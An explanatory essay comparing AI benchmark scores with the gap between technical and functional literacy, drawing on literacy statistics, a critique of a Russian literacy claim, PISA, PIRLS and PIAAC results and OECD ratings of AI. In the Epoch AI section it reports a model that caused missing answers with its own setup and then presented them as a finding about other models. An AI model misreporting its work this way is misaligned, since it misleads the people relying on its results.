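# Do AI benchmark scores show that a model can do real tasks? The comparison with technical and functional literacy

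## What do literacy rates, functional literacy tests and AI benchmarks measure?

Technical literacy, also called nominal literacy, is the ability to read and write a short, simple statement. National literacy rates measure the share of people who have it. Functional literacy is the ability to use reading, writing and calculation for the tasks that a person's life and community require. Many adults lack it, even where almost everyone is technically literate. AI models seem to have a similar gap between their benchmark scores and their real work. They score very high on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading, but people who give the same models real work often send the results back.

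People who can read may still have trouble understanding a medicine label. Interviewers for a long-running study of older people in England showed participants an invented label, similar to the one on a bottle of aspirin, and asked four questions about it. The OECD had developed the test with Statistics Canada, according to *Internet use, social engagement and health literacy decline during ageing*. A review of 19 publications, *Association between health literacy and mortality*, lists a British study that found low health literacy in 2,579 of 7,857 older adults, apparently using the same four questions. Most of those 2,579 would presumably have told a census taker that they could read.

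The AI case comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In October 2026 its staff gave six models 11 tasks drawn from their own jobs. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was tied for first place at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that when GPT-6 Astra was asked for a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on how much text they could generate so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them. Across all the tasks, the two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would hold an employee to, and Hong and colleagues judged that every piece of work would be "rejected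 or revised" if a human had submitted it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models a few weeks later, including the two that by then led the index, and found that none met the employee standard.

Are these two gaps of the same kind? The answer depends a good deal on what the numbers on each side measure.

### How countries count literate people

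UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, defined illiteracy and functional illiteracy in a 1978 resolution of its General Conference. Under the resolution, a person is illiterate if they cannot read and write, "with understanding", a "short simple statement" about everyday life. A person is functionally illiterate if they cannot take part in "all those activities in which literacy is required" for their group and community to function effectively, and for them to keep using reading, writing and calculation for their own development and that of their group and community.

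The definition of illiteracy sets the same standard for everyone, and the standard is low because the statement is short and its subject familiar. The standard for functional illiteracy varies with where and how a person lives. Someone who reads well enough for a farm in one country may be functionally illiterate in a city in another. The definition is also strict, because the word "all", taken literally, would count anyone who couldn't complete even one tax form as functionally illiterate.

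The literacy rate measures only basic literacy. The UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *SDG indicator metadata* (2025) defines it as the number of literate people in an age group divided by the number of people in that group whose literacy status is known. The same document warns that literacy "should be differentiated from functional literacy". An older description of the indicator, the UN's *Target 4.6 replacement proposal from Singapore metadata*, states that the rate "conveys no information on functional literacy skills".

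Very few of the people counted in literacy rates have taken a test. The figure often rests on one question in a census or household survey, such as "can you read and write?", as Our World in Data's *How is literacy measured?* (2018) explains. In many surveys one person answers for the whole household, which makes the count less reliable for women and children. A respondent who can draw the shape of his own name may count that as writing. UNESCO's 1989 wording called a person literate "who says he/she can both read and write", according to Data For India's *How India measures literacy*.

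Other governments infer literacy from schooling. The Education for All Global Monitoring Report's *Understandings of literacy* (2006) collected the definitions that 107 countries used between 1995 and 2004, which varied widely. Greece required six years of primary school and Paraguay two. Mali classed anyone who had never attended school as illiterate, even a person who could read and write. China required city dwellers to know 2,000 characters and villagers 1,500. When household surveys do test people, the test is usually to read one short sentence aloud, according to the OECD's *Improving the collection of information on literacy proficiency in household surveys*.

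The literacy rate is still informative. Countries with high official rates also tend to do well on the one-sentence tests, and Our World in Data finds that the changes over decades are much larger than the errors at any one date. But the rate does not show differences in reading skill among countries near the top of the range. Japan and Italy have almost identical, nearly perfect rates, yet their adults score quite differently on a proper reading test.

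In 2018, the UN's global indicator for adult literacy, 4.6.1, was defined as the share of people who reach a fixed level of functional literacy and numeracy. But the statisticians responsible for it reported that countries applied no common standards, according to IISD's *UNESCO outlines statistical challenges of measuring literacy, numeracy* (2018). By July 2025, indicator 4.6.1 was the plain literacy rate.

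### Where functional literacy came from

Armies supplied much of the early evidence that a person can read and still be unable to use a text. In 1942 the US Army had to defer 433,000 draftees who could not follow written instructions for basic military tasks, according to the encyclopedia entry *Functional Literacy*. The Ministry of Education's *Pamphlet 18* reports that in Britain W. D. Wall tested mechanical reading and comprehension separately in army recruits who read poorly, and that they were much further behind in comprehension.

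The US Census Bureau counted anyone with less than five years of schooling as functionally illiterate. *Functional Literacy* dates this rule to 1947, but Infoplease's *Illiteracy* places it in the 1940 census, which would make the term older than the army's wartime screening. After the Adult Education Act of 1966, the American standard rose to twelve years of schooling.

William Gray gave functional literacy its lasting definition in *The Teaching of Reading and Writing*, his 1956 survey for UNESCO. For Gray, functionally literate people can "engage effectively in all those activities in which literacy is normally assumed" in their own culture or group. The 1978 resolution repeats much of this phrase. In between, UNESCO tied functional literacy to economic growth. Its Experimental World Literacy Programme, which the General Conference launched in 1966, taught reading together with job skills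 in eleven countries. The programme ended in 1973, and the Education for All Global Monitoring Report records that most observers considered it a failure. The literacy scholar David Barton, in a passage reproduced as New Learning Online's *Barton on Literacy and Economic Development*, observes that although Gray defined literacy relative to a culture, functional literacy teaching often meant a single set of skills that was supposed to apply anywhere.

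Gray's definition also makes functional literacy hard to measure. If literacy demands differ between communities, no single test can measure functional literacy exactly, and some governments have gone back to using schooling instead. Brazil's statistics institute, for example, classed people as functionally literate once they had completed four grades. Schooling is a weak substitute because, as *A Review about Functional Illiteracy* (Vágvölgyi, Coldea and colleagues, 2016) points out, adults can become functionally illiterate after a successful school career.

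Three international studies do better, because they put texts in front of people and mark the answers:

- PIRLS, the Progress in International Reading Literacy Study, tests children in their fourth year of school, at about age ten. It began in 2001, and the children answer questions on passages they have just read.
- PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, is the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Its tasks call for applying school knowledge to situations from life, more than for reproducing a syllabus.
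- PIAAC, the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, is the OECD's test of adults, and it covers literacy and numeracy. It defines literacy by what people do with written texts in pursuing their goals and taking part in society, which makes it the nearest thing to an international measure of functional literacy in adults.

### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark gives every AI model the same tasks and grades the answers in the same way, so that the scores can be compared. The simplest kind resembles a multiple-choice school exam. Here is an invented question: A ball is thrown straight up at 20 metres per second. If gravity is 10 metres per second squared and there is no air resistance, does the ball rise 10, 20, 40 or 80 metres? The correct answer is 20. A program compares the model's choice with the answer key and awards one point or none. A model that answers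 870 of 1,000 such questions correctly scores 87%.

Newer benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that work through many steps on their own, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Agents already fill in online forms and update customer records outside tests. To test an agent, designers build a small working environment and set a job in it. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, has 50 environments containing 1,789 files. In one case, a client called Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether it would be better to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly worked out that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not mention that Anna would lose the break around the end of August 2027, which she would need to know if the sale were delayed.

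When a task has no single correct answer, its designers often write a rubric, a list of separate requirements that graders check the work against. The results can be reported as the average share of requirements met or as the pass rate, the share of whole tasks done acceptably. These percentages can be very different. Suppose a model does ten tasks with 20 requirements each and meets 13 of the 20 every time. Its average is 65%, but its pass rate is zero if a task passes only when the work meets every requirement. Epoch's 65% is an average of this kind, so it is consistent with the verdict that all the work needed redoing.

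Published leaderboards show the same spread. On the 122 public tasks of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, has a pass rate of 45.9% and a score of 77.4%. The score evidently gives credit for partly finished work. The two measures can also rank models differently. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 passes slightly more of these tasks than GPT-6 Astra (43.4% against 42.6%) but has a lower score (71.6% against 73.1%).

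Some benchmarks compare the model with a person instead. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare each project the AI finishes with a paid professional's version, and the score is the percentage of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, the highest figure in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An exam score is on a different scale, so a score of 87% on an exam does not mean that a model is five or six times as good.

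A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them or measure further improvement. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model explores and solves unfamiliar environments, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. OpenAI describes these last two results as the limit of what the tests can measure. OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, is not yet saturated. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

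### The proposed comparison

A model's technical capability is what it achieves on specified, gradable tasks under test conditions. Functional competence is doing real tasks, in the setting where they arise, to the standard of the person who needs them done. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho used a workable version of that standard. A task counted as completed only if Ho would want to use the result in practice. The comparison with literacy pairs the terms as follows.

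| | People and texts | AI models and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The narrower ability | Technical literacy: reading and writing a short simple statement | Technical capability: succeeding at specified, gradable tasks under test conditions |
| Its usual measure | The literacy rate, from a census answer or years of schooling | The benchmark score |
| The ability that matters in use | Functional literacy: using reading, writing and calculation for what life and community demand | Functional competence: doing real tasks, where they arise, to the standard of the person who needs them |
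| Its nearest measure | Tests with realistic texts, such as PIAAC | Review of finished work by people who would have to use it |

People often use Russia to illustrate the difference between technical and functional literacy. More than 99% of Russians count as literate, but according to a widely repeated claim, only a third of those who finish secondary school can understand a scientific or literary text.

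## Where does the Russian finding come from, and does it hold up?

The claim combines an ordinary national literacy rate for adults, more than 99%, with a figure of one third that describes teenagers leaving school. The one-third figure comes from Lyudmila Yasukova, a psychologist who ran a social psychology laboratory at St Petersburg State University. The English version of the claim credits "a 2015 study", but Yasukova published an article in a popular science magazine, *Nauka i Zhizn* ("Science and Life"). The article does not include the 99% figure.

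### A sentence without data

Yasukova writes near the end of *Неграмотность* ("Illiteracy"), under the heading "Results of research", that literacy is constantly falling and that only a third of pupils leaving the 11th grade can now understand the content of scientific and literary texts. The 11th grade is the last year of Russian secondary school, which pupils finish at 17 or 18. She attributes the finding to "our studies" but does not give the number of pupils, their schools, the texts they read or the score that counted as understanding.

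Yasukova had made similar statements before. In *Психолого-педагогические причины неграмотности современных школьников* (2007), an article on the causes of illiteracy among schoolchildren, she wrote that "more than 60%" of pupils left school with a deficient reading skill. By 2011 she put the figure at about 70%. In a second article from 2015, *Как остановить дальнейшее падение качества образования?*, on how to stop the decline of education, she gave no figure but wrote that the absolute majority of school leavers could not read literature or science with understanding. None of these articles describes a sample.

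The "third" looks like what remains after subtracting the 70%. If so, the magazine sentence is harsher than Yasukova's 2007 claim. She allowed that pupils with a deficient reading skill could understand simply written texts on familiar subjects, but said they understood the long, complicated sentences of literary works only partially and in a distorted form. The magazine sentence describes such people as unable to understand difficult texts.

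The percentages may come from Yasukova's method of classifying readers by how much text they take in as a single unit of meaning. A proper reader grasps a whole sentence at once. A weaker one assembles it from two or three phrases, and the weakest reads word by word and has forgotten the beginning of the sentence by the end. Yasukova wrote in 2007 that she had designed a test to identify this unit and that psychologists used the test fairly widely.

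A test sheet for fifth-graders, *Тест на оценку сформированности навыков чтения*, uses the same scheme in very similar words. It names no author, but it is probably Yasukova's test or derived from it. Children have about seven minutes to fill ten gaps in a passage from Hans Christian Andersen's *The Wild Swans*. Those who give eight or nine suitable answers are rated good readers who take in whole sentences. Those who give five to seven are rated as having a reading skill that is "not fully formed". The instructions add that a child who gets only the first, third and fourth gaps wrong may understand texts perfectly well but lack verbal fluency, even though that child's score of seven falls in the "not fully formed" range.

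I would not lean on this sheet too heavily, because nothing ties it to the figure for 11th-graders.

If Yasukova did use a similar test on school-leavers, "can understand a scientific text" would mean that they supplied enough suitable words in a short story. Her test manuals, published in 2001 for grades 3 to 6 and in 2005 for older pupils, may contain real data, but data from 2005 could not show what school-leavers could do in 2015.

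### The hen and the puppy

Yasukova's most striking evidence comes from much younger children. Her laboratory tested pupils at the end of first grade and in second grade who had passed the school's check of "reading technique", in which a child reads aloud to a teacher. Each child read aloud two sentences about a speckled, crested hen, taken from a story by the children's writer Yevgeny Charushin. The picture beside the sentences showed a puppy. According to Yasukova, all the children read the sentences loudly and easily, but when asked whom the text was about, they confidently answered that it was about a dog. They could repeat the sentences almost word for word and still gave the same answer.

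If the account is accurate, these children could read words aloud and remember them without using their meaning. This is close to the difference between technical and functional literacy, and it takes a minute to demonstrate.

The finding is weaker as evidence about reading ability. Yasukova does not say how many children took part, and she reports no comparison group that read the same sentences without the picture. Children also had some reason to answer "a dog" if they knew the series the story belongs to, which is about a puppy called Tomka, or if they had learned to look at the illustration for help.

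Another of her experiments suggests a different explanation. Her laboratory asked adults to read newspaper articles or scientific papers aloud, with expression, and then summarise them. All of them had trouble with this, but none did when they read similar texts silently. Reading aloud evidently takes attention away from meaning, even in people who understand such texts well. The children were also reading aloud, so they may have failed to understand sentences that they could have understood if they had read them silently. Testing the children on silent reading would have helped to separate these possibilities, but Yasukova does not report such a test.

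### Are the schools to blame?

One of Yasukova's two explanations is that schools train children to say the words of a text aloud and mistake that for reading. In the reading-technique check, speed counts most, then expression and accuracy, and comprehension least. A child who reads the text quickly passes, and the teacher may never ask what it was about.

The other explanation is the teaching method. Yasukova writes that until the mid-1980s, Russian children began with letters and learned to spell from what they saw. New programmes, which drew on the work of the psychologist Daniil Elkonin, began with the sounds of speech and introduced letters later. Yasukova believes that children taught this way treat a word's spelling as secondary to its sound. When one teacher introduced the letter "a" and asked for a word that began with it, the class offered *agurets*, which is how the Russian word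 for cucumber sounds, though its spelling begins with "o". Another pupil left the soft sign, a silent letter, off the end of a word. When asked which letter belonged there, he answered "green", the colour of the counter that stood for soft consonants in sound exercises.

These stories make it plausible that the method causes spelling mistakes. They are much weaker evidence about comprehension, since a child who writes *agurets* still knows what a cucumber is. Yasukova tends to treat poor spelling and poor comprehension as one problem. Her evidence that earlier generations read better is largely that they spelled better. She recalls final-year pupils in ordinary schools making two to four mistakes in a ten-page essay. She also says PISA checks whether 15-year-olds can read and write correctly, although its reading test does not measure spelling.

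Her argument from deaf pupils has a similar problem. She worked in a school for deaf children for four years and reports that most of them wrote correctly and understood their textbooks, although they could not hear speech sounds. This may show that children can learn to read without sound analysis, but not that sound analysis harms children who can hear.

The international results are a more serious difficulty. Yasukova blames primary schools for Russia's 27th place among 32 countries in PISA 2000 and its 32nd place among 40 in a 2003 study. But PIRLS tests Russian children at the end of primary school, and in 2006 they had the best results of all 40 participating countries, according to the editors' introduction to Kuznetsova's *Сильные и слабые стороны читательской деятельности выпускников российской начальной школы*. Those children had learned to read under the programmes that Yasukova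 condemns.

The PIRLS 2006 results are hard to reconcile with her statement that only two or three children in a primary class read properly. In that study, 61% of the Russian pupils reached the "high" benchmark, which requires making inferences from the text as well as finding facts in it. The results came out shortly after her 2007 article, so she could not have used them there, but she could have used them in 2015 and did not.

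PIRLS leaves part of the dispute open. Its passages suit ten-year-olds, and the children can look back at them while they answer, so a pupil who reads slowly, phrase by phrase, could do well and still be unable to follow a long novel at 17. But children who only sounded out the words without understanding them would not have come first.

### Top at ten, below average at fifteen

Russia's first place in PIRLS was puzzling because its 15-year-olds had scored below the OECD average in each of the first four rounds of PISA.

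| PISA round | Russia, reading | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 462 | 500 |
| 2003 | 442 | 494 |
| 2006 | 440 | 492 |
| 2009 | 459 | 493 |
| 2012 | 475 | 496 |
| 2015 | 495 | 493 |
| 2018 | 479 | 487 |

Part of the difference comes from which countries took part. Finland, South Korea, Japan, Australia and Ireland were all in the top ten in PISA 2000, and none of them entered PIRLS 2006. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because France, the United States, Spain, Italy and Germany all finished ahead of Russia in PISA 2000 and behind it in PIRLS 2006. Nor is it just that the two tests assessed different generations. The Russian fourth-graders of 2006 were about 16 when PISA 2012 took place, and the Russian pupils tested in that round, who were from almost the same age group, scored 21 points below the OECD average.

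The two main possible explanations are that Russian pupils fall behind after primary school and that the two tests measure different things. Tsukerman, Kovaleva and Kuznetsova's *Победа в PIRLS и поражение в PISA* ("Victory in PIRLS and defeat in PISA", 2011) describes PIRLS as indicating how ready children are to learn from texts, and PISA as indicating how ready teenagers are to use texts for a wide range of everyday, social and educational tasks. A pupil could therefore do well in PIRLS and later do poorly in PISA without having got worse at reading.

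Tsukerman and colleagues combined the two approaches in a single test of four texts and 51 questions, which they gave to pupils in grades 4, 6 and 9. They called it *Tyani-Tolkai*, the Russian name for the pushmi-pullyu, the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end. Because all three grades took the same test, a difference between younger and older pupils can no longer come from a change of test.

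Galina Tsukerman has a stake in this dispute because she co-wrote the teaching materials that Yasukova attacks by name, including a passage that describes reading as voicing written signs. But Russia's PIRLS ranking does not depend on her work, and her later findings are unflattering to Russian schools.

In *Становление читательской грамотности, или Новые похождения Тяни-Толкая* (2015), Tsukerman, Kovaleva and Kuznetsova report on three groups of pupils whom they tested twice, one or two years apart. In all three groups, pupils who had started with low scores improved considerably, while the best readers got worse. The researchers conclude that Russian teachers lack methods for developing children who already read well.

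Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation for at least some of this. Every test score includes some luck. Some of the pupils who scored highest on the first test had a good day, so the group's average tends to drop the second time even if nobody's reading has changed. The lowest scorers' average tends to rise for the same reason. Together, these changes produce the pattern that the researchers found.

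The international tests give some independent support to their conclusion, because they use whole national samples rather than pupils selected by an earlier score. In PIRLS 2006, which tested pupils aged about ten, 19% of Russian pupils reached the "advanced" benchmark, against a median of 7% across the participating countries. In PISA 2018, which tested fifteen-year-olds, 5% of Russian pupils reached the top two levels in reading, against an OECD average of 9%.

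The weaker readers did not show the same deficit. In PISA 2018, 78% of Russian pupils reached Level 2 or above, about the same as the OECD average of 77%. A pupil at Level 2 can find the main idea in a text of moderate length, while a pupil at Level 5, one of the top two levels, can handle long texts and abstract ideas.

Yasukova's figure of a third falls between 78% and 5%, so there is some standard that a third of Russian 15-year-olds would meet. We can't tell whether her figure is too low, too high or about right without knowing what standard she used. Her school leavers should also do somewhat better than the PISA sample, because they are two years older and many weaker pupils leave for vocational colleges after ninth grade.

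Her claim of a constant decline does not fit the scores. Russia's PISA reading score rose by 35 points between 2006 and 2012, and these results were available when the magazine article appeared. The score rose again in 2015, then partly fell back in 2018. Primary pupils did well throughout. Russia scored 581 in PIRLS 2016, the highest of any country, and 567 in PIRLS 2021, still among the leaders.

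### What Russian adults can do

School tests cannot show whether the adults behind the 99% can use what they read. The closest evidence comes from PIAAC, which covers ages 16 to 65. Russia joined its first round, around 2012. Russian adults averaged 275 points in literacy, and the OECD average was 273. PIAAC also groups people into levels by the difficulty of the tasks that they can usually do:

| PIAAC literacy level | Share of Russian adults |
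|---|---|
| Level 1 or below | 13% |
| Level 2 | 35% |
| Level 3 | 41% |
| Level 4 or 5 | 11% |

People at Level 1 can typically find a single piece of information in a short text. Level 3 tasks often involve long or dense texts and require the reader to draw inferences or combine information from several places. By that standard, about half of Russian adults could not cope with a demanding text.

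The Russian sample left out Moscow, whose residents are better educated than the rest of the country, so the true national average may have been a little higher. The OECD also published the Russian data as preliminary and warned that they might change. An error of a few points would matter for Russia's ranking, but it would leave most of the gap between half and 99%.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim, that nearly all Russian adults can read and write a simple statement but about half fall short of the level needed to work with long or dense texts. No published data support the figure of one third for school-leavers, so it should not be used as a measurement. Russian adults scored about as well as the OECD average, so the same gap between technical and functional literacy exists in many countries where almost everyone can read.

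## How do AI models score on tests of functional literacy?

AI models score well on tests of functional literacy. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, already answered more of PISA's reading questions correctly than the average 15-year-old. This complicates the comparison with literacy, because tests such as PISA and PIAAC are the evidence that many people who count as literate cannot use a demanding text. If models pass the same tests but people keep sending the models' work back, the tests must fail to measure something the work requires.

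### What PIAAC asks people to do

PIAAC's literacy questions use texts that adults come across at home, at work, in training and in public life, such as brochures, websites and product reviews. Some questions are multiple-choice. Others require people to type an answer or highlight it in the text, according to the OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*. None of them tests writing.

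The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* describes several unreleased questions. In an easy one, "Banking", test-takers read a very short text message from a bank with an identification code and say how long the code is valid. The answer is easy to find because the message contains only one reference to time, although the word "code" appears in three places.

"Desk Cycling" is one of the harder questions. It includes an article about a small pedalling device that fits under a desk, and a blog where four people describe using one. The reader has to choose a statement that the study director quoted in the article and a particular blogger would both agree with. Some of the wrong options fit only one of the two, and others fit a different blogger.

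PIAAC places people and questions on the same 500-point scale. Banking is at 161 points and Desk Cycling at 362. The scale has six levels:

| Level | Score | What people at this level can typically do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Under 176 | Understand single sentences and find a word or number in a very short text |
| 1 | 176–225 | Find clearly signposted information on one page |
| 2 | 226–275 | Find information in longer texts with some distractions, and make simple inferences |
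| 3 | 276–325 | Compare and evaluate information across long or dense texts |
| 4 | 326–375 | Answer complex questions about long texts full of distracting information |
| 5 | 376 or more | The test provides no direct evidence |

Most adults below Level 1 can still tell whether a sentence makes sense. Many of them would presumably count as literate in national statistics.

The test has no questions hard enough to show what people at Level 5, the top level, can do. The OECD left out tasks with several connected goals or very long and complex sets of documents, mostly because they would have taken too much testing time. It still considers such tasks part of literacy.

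### How answers become a score

PIAAC calculates its scores with item response theory, which treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on both the person and the question. A common version of the model is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the person's proficiency.
- b is the question's difficulty, the proficiency at which a person has a 50% chance of success.
- a is the question's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with proficiency.

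The function exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

For example, people with 350 points have a 67% chance of correctly answering a real question called "Summer Streets", and people with 369 points have an 80% chance, according to the OECD's *Relationship between the level of descriptors*. These two probabilities are enough to work out a and b. Rearranging the formula gives a(θ − b) = ln(P / (1 − P)), which is 0.71 when P is 67% and 1.39 when P is 80%. The difference of 0.68 is spread over 19 points, so a is about 0.036 and b is about 330.

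Someone with 300 points is 30 points below b, so a(θ − b) is −1.08 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(1.08)), or about 25%. For someone with 400 points, the same calculation gives 93%.

The chance of answering a question correctly rises gradually with a person's score, so there is no score at which people suddenly become able to answer it. *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention*, by Andrew Kolstad of the US National Center for Education Statistics, shows this with data from the 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey. Even on the question that separated strong from weak readers most sharply, out of 165, anyone who scored between roughly 250 and 350 could get it right or wrong, and that range is as wide as two levels.

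### How often does a person have to succeed?

In a survey, a person "can do" a task if their chance of success reaches a chosen threshold, called the response probability. PIAAC sets it at 67%, so a person who scores 300 points correctly answers about two thirds of the questions with a difficulty of 300. The same person correctly answers 95% of questions at 250 points and 28% of those at 350.

PIAAC's two predecessors, the International Adult Literacy Survey and the Adult Literacy and Life Skills Survey, used 80%. The OECD lowered the figure to bring PIAAC closer to PISA.

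A change like this can affect how many people a survey counts as low-skilled, even if nobody's reading has changed. The 1992 American survey also used 80%. Kolstad kept the same kinds of task in each level and recalculated the score people would need if the survey had required a different chance of success.

| Required chance of success | Boundary between Levels 2 and 3 | US adults in Levels 1 and 2 |
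|---|---|---|
| 80% | 275 | 47% |
| 65% | 250 | 32% |
| 50% | 230 | 22% |
| 20% | 185 | 10% |

PIAAC's own move from 80% to 67% did not shift people between levels in this way, because the OECD based the level boundaries on those of the older surveys. The move instead changed the meaning of each level, which the OECD now describes in terms of harder tasks that people complete less reliably.

Kolstad argues that a high threshold suits claims that people have mastered a task. But readers of these surveys often want to know what adults can't do, and many people just below an 80% threshold would succeed more often than they fail. Kolstad suggests that a threshold as low as 20% might be more appropriate for claims that people can't do a task.

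Most American adults in the two lowest levels said they read and wrote English "well" or "very well". Some of them were probably overconfident, but the 80% rule may explain some of the conflict between their answers and their scores. The measured gap between technical and functional literacy therefore depends partly on a choice the test designers make.

### What the 2023 survey found

The latest PIAAC survey tested 160,000 people in 31 countries and economies. On average across participating OECD countries, 26% of adults scored at or below Level 1 in literacy and 11.7% reached Level 4 or above, according to GESIS's *Presentations from the PIAAC Conference 2025*. Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden did very well in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. The OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* also reports that 18% of adults lacked even the most basic skills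 in any of the three subjects.

International Education News' *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need?* (2024) reports that literacy improved only in Finland and Denmark after the first round of testing, which began in 2011. Elsewhere scores stayed about the same or fell, and they fell most among the weakest adults.

### Experts predicted how AI would do

The OECD's first two studies of AI and PIAAC did not run any AI systems. In 2016 the OECD asked 11 computer scientists to judge whether existing technology could answer the test's questions. Elliott reported the results in 2017 in the OECD's *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*. In literacy, the experts' ratings put AI at about the level of adults at Level 2, according to the OECD's *Setting the stage*.

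A second group of 11 experts repeated the exercise in 2021 with PIAAC's 57 literacy questions. They had to imagine adapting existing AI to the test in no more than a year and for no more than $1 million. They rated each question from 0% (AI could not answer it) to 100% (AI could answer it). The OECD excluded undecided ratings and counted a question as solvable if most of the remaining ratings were favourable.

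The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* reports that, by this measure, AI could answer 80% of the questions, up from 55% in 2016. An average adult would be expected to answer 50%, and an adult at Level 4 would be expected to answer 86%.

| Difficulty of the questions | Experts' estimate for AI, 2016 | Experts' estimate for AI, 2021 | Average adult |
|---|---|---|---|
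| Level 1 or below | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 68% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| Level 4 or above | 20% | 70% | 20% |

The experts predicted that AI would be able to answer all the literacy questions by 2026, and all the numeracy questions too.

These percentages are less exact than they look. In 2021, experts' estimates of the share of literacy questions that AI could answer ranged from 46% to 100%, and a fifth of the ratings were "maybe" or "don't know". The OECD brought in four more specialists for numeracy, where one group of experts rated AI low on most questions and another rated it high. The combined results implied that AI had become worse at numeracy since 2016, which the OECD considered implausible.

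A year before ChatGPT came out, much of the experts' disagreement was about what should count as being able to do the test. They generally agreed that systems trained on enough similar questions could solve most of the PIAAC questions one at a time, but that such systems would have no practical use. Some counted this as success. Others gave lower ratings because they expected a single system to understand what it read and handle similar questions from outside the test.

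### Models that took the tests

Once ChatGPT was available, the OECD could give questions to a model directly, and it used questions from PISA rather than PIAAC. GPT-3.5, the first model behind ChatGPT, answered 73% of the reading questions and 66% of the science questions correctly, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*. GPT-4 answered 85% and 84% correctly. Both models beat the average student in both subjects.

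The models did worse in mathematics. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports that GPT-3.5 solved 35% of a set of PISA mathematics tasks and GPT-4 solved 40%, while students averaged 51%.

Reading tests for older students gave a similar result. In *Text understanding in GPT-4 versus humans*, GPT-4 did considerably better than high school and university students on difficult passages from admission tests written for those students.

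Nobody appears to have published a current model's results on PIAAC's own literacy questions, so the prediction for 2026 has not been checked directly. It has very likely come true, at least for text-only questions. GPT-4 is more than three years old, and models have since improved enormously, even in mathematics, where GPT-4 was weak. GPT-6 Astra has a near-perfect score on FrontierMath, so it is hard to believe that it would fail questions about an article on desk cycling.

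The OECD has developed a different way to rate AI, the AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025. It uses a scale from 1 to 5 in each of nine areas, including language, creativity and problem solving. Level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. A group of 30 researchers and assessment specialists based the ratings on benchmarks and other evidence, and used their own judgement where evidence was missing. They rated large language models at Level 3 for language and Level 1 for problem solving, according to *From PISA to AI*.

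Those ratings are too old to describe today's models. The experts finalised them in November 2024 and did not include reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* concludes that human tests such as PISA and PIAAC are useful for AI mainly as inspiration for new tests. The OECD also placed language models two levels below full human ability on its language scale, although GPT-4 had beaten the average student in reading well over a year earlier. It evidently did not think a high reading score proved that a model could do everything people do with language.

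### Why a pass means less for a model

PIAAC can distinguish people who are functionally literate from people who are only technically literate, but it can't make the equivalent distinction for AI models if they answer nearly all its questions correctly and still produce work that an employer would send back. For a model, PIAAC is another benchmark of technical capability, because each question is specified in advance and has an answer that a grader can check.

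The missing questions at the top of the scale matter much more when testing AI models than in a survey of adults, where they make little difference because few people reach even Level 4. The OECD left out questions with large sets of documents and several connected goals, but jobs often involve both. Surge AI's tax benchmark, for example, averages about 36 files per environment.

The view that models are functionally literate and fail at work for other reasons is partly right. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set the text limit too low in Epoch's pilot experiment, but not because it had misread a document. If models' failures have other causes, a literacy test won't detect the weakness, and the comparison needs a different measure for AI.

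Tests designed for humans also leave out many abilities that their designers can assume people have. The OECD gives the example of counting the objects in a picture. Almost everyone can see the objects, so the task tests whether a person can count. For an AI system, it may mainly test whether the system can recognise the objects.

### Does the scale mean the same thing for a model?

Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) writes this as F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where F is the probability distribution of the answers x, w is the ability or trait, and v is the group.

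This means that each question has the same a and b for everyone in the formula for a correct answer. A scale built from human answers therefore works for models only if the questions keep their relative difficulty. If "Banking" is much easier than "Desk Cycling" for people, it should also be much easier for a model.

This may not always hold. In 2021 the OECD's experts discussed a Level 2 question that asked readers to find two countries on a bar chart. Most adults at Level 3 would find it fairly easy, but the experts were evenly divided on whether AI could do it. A model that failed on charts but did well on dense prose could get the same total as a person by answering quite different questions correctly. Its total would then be a poor guide to which new tasks it could do.

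Comparisons between people can have this problem too. The share of Polish adults below Level 2 in literacy rose from 18.8% in the first PIAAC survey to 39% in 2023, even though the population had become much more educated. Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś (2026) ask in *Did Illiteracy Double in Poland?* whether the way people responded to the test, or the interviewers who gave it, could explain some of the increase. If so, scores from the two surveys do not measure quite the same thing.

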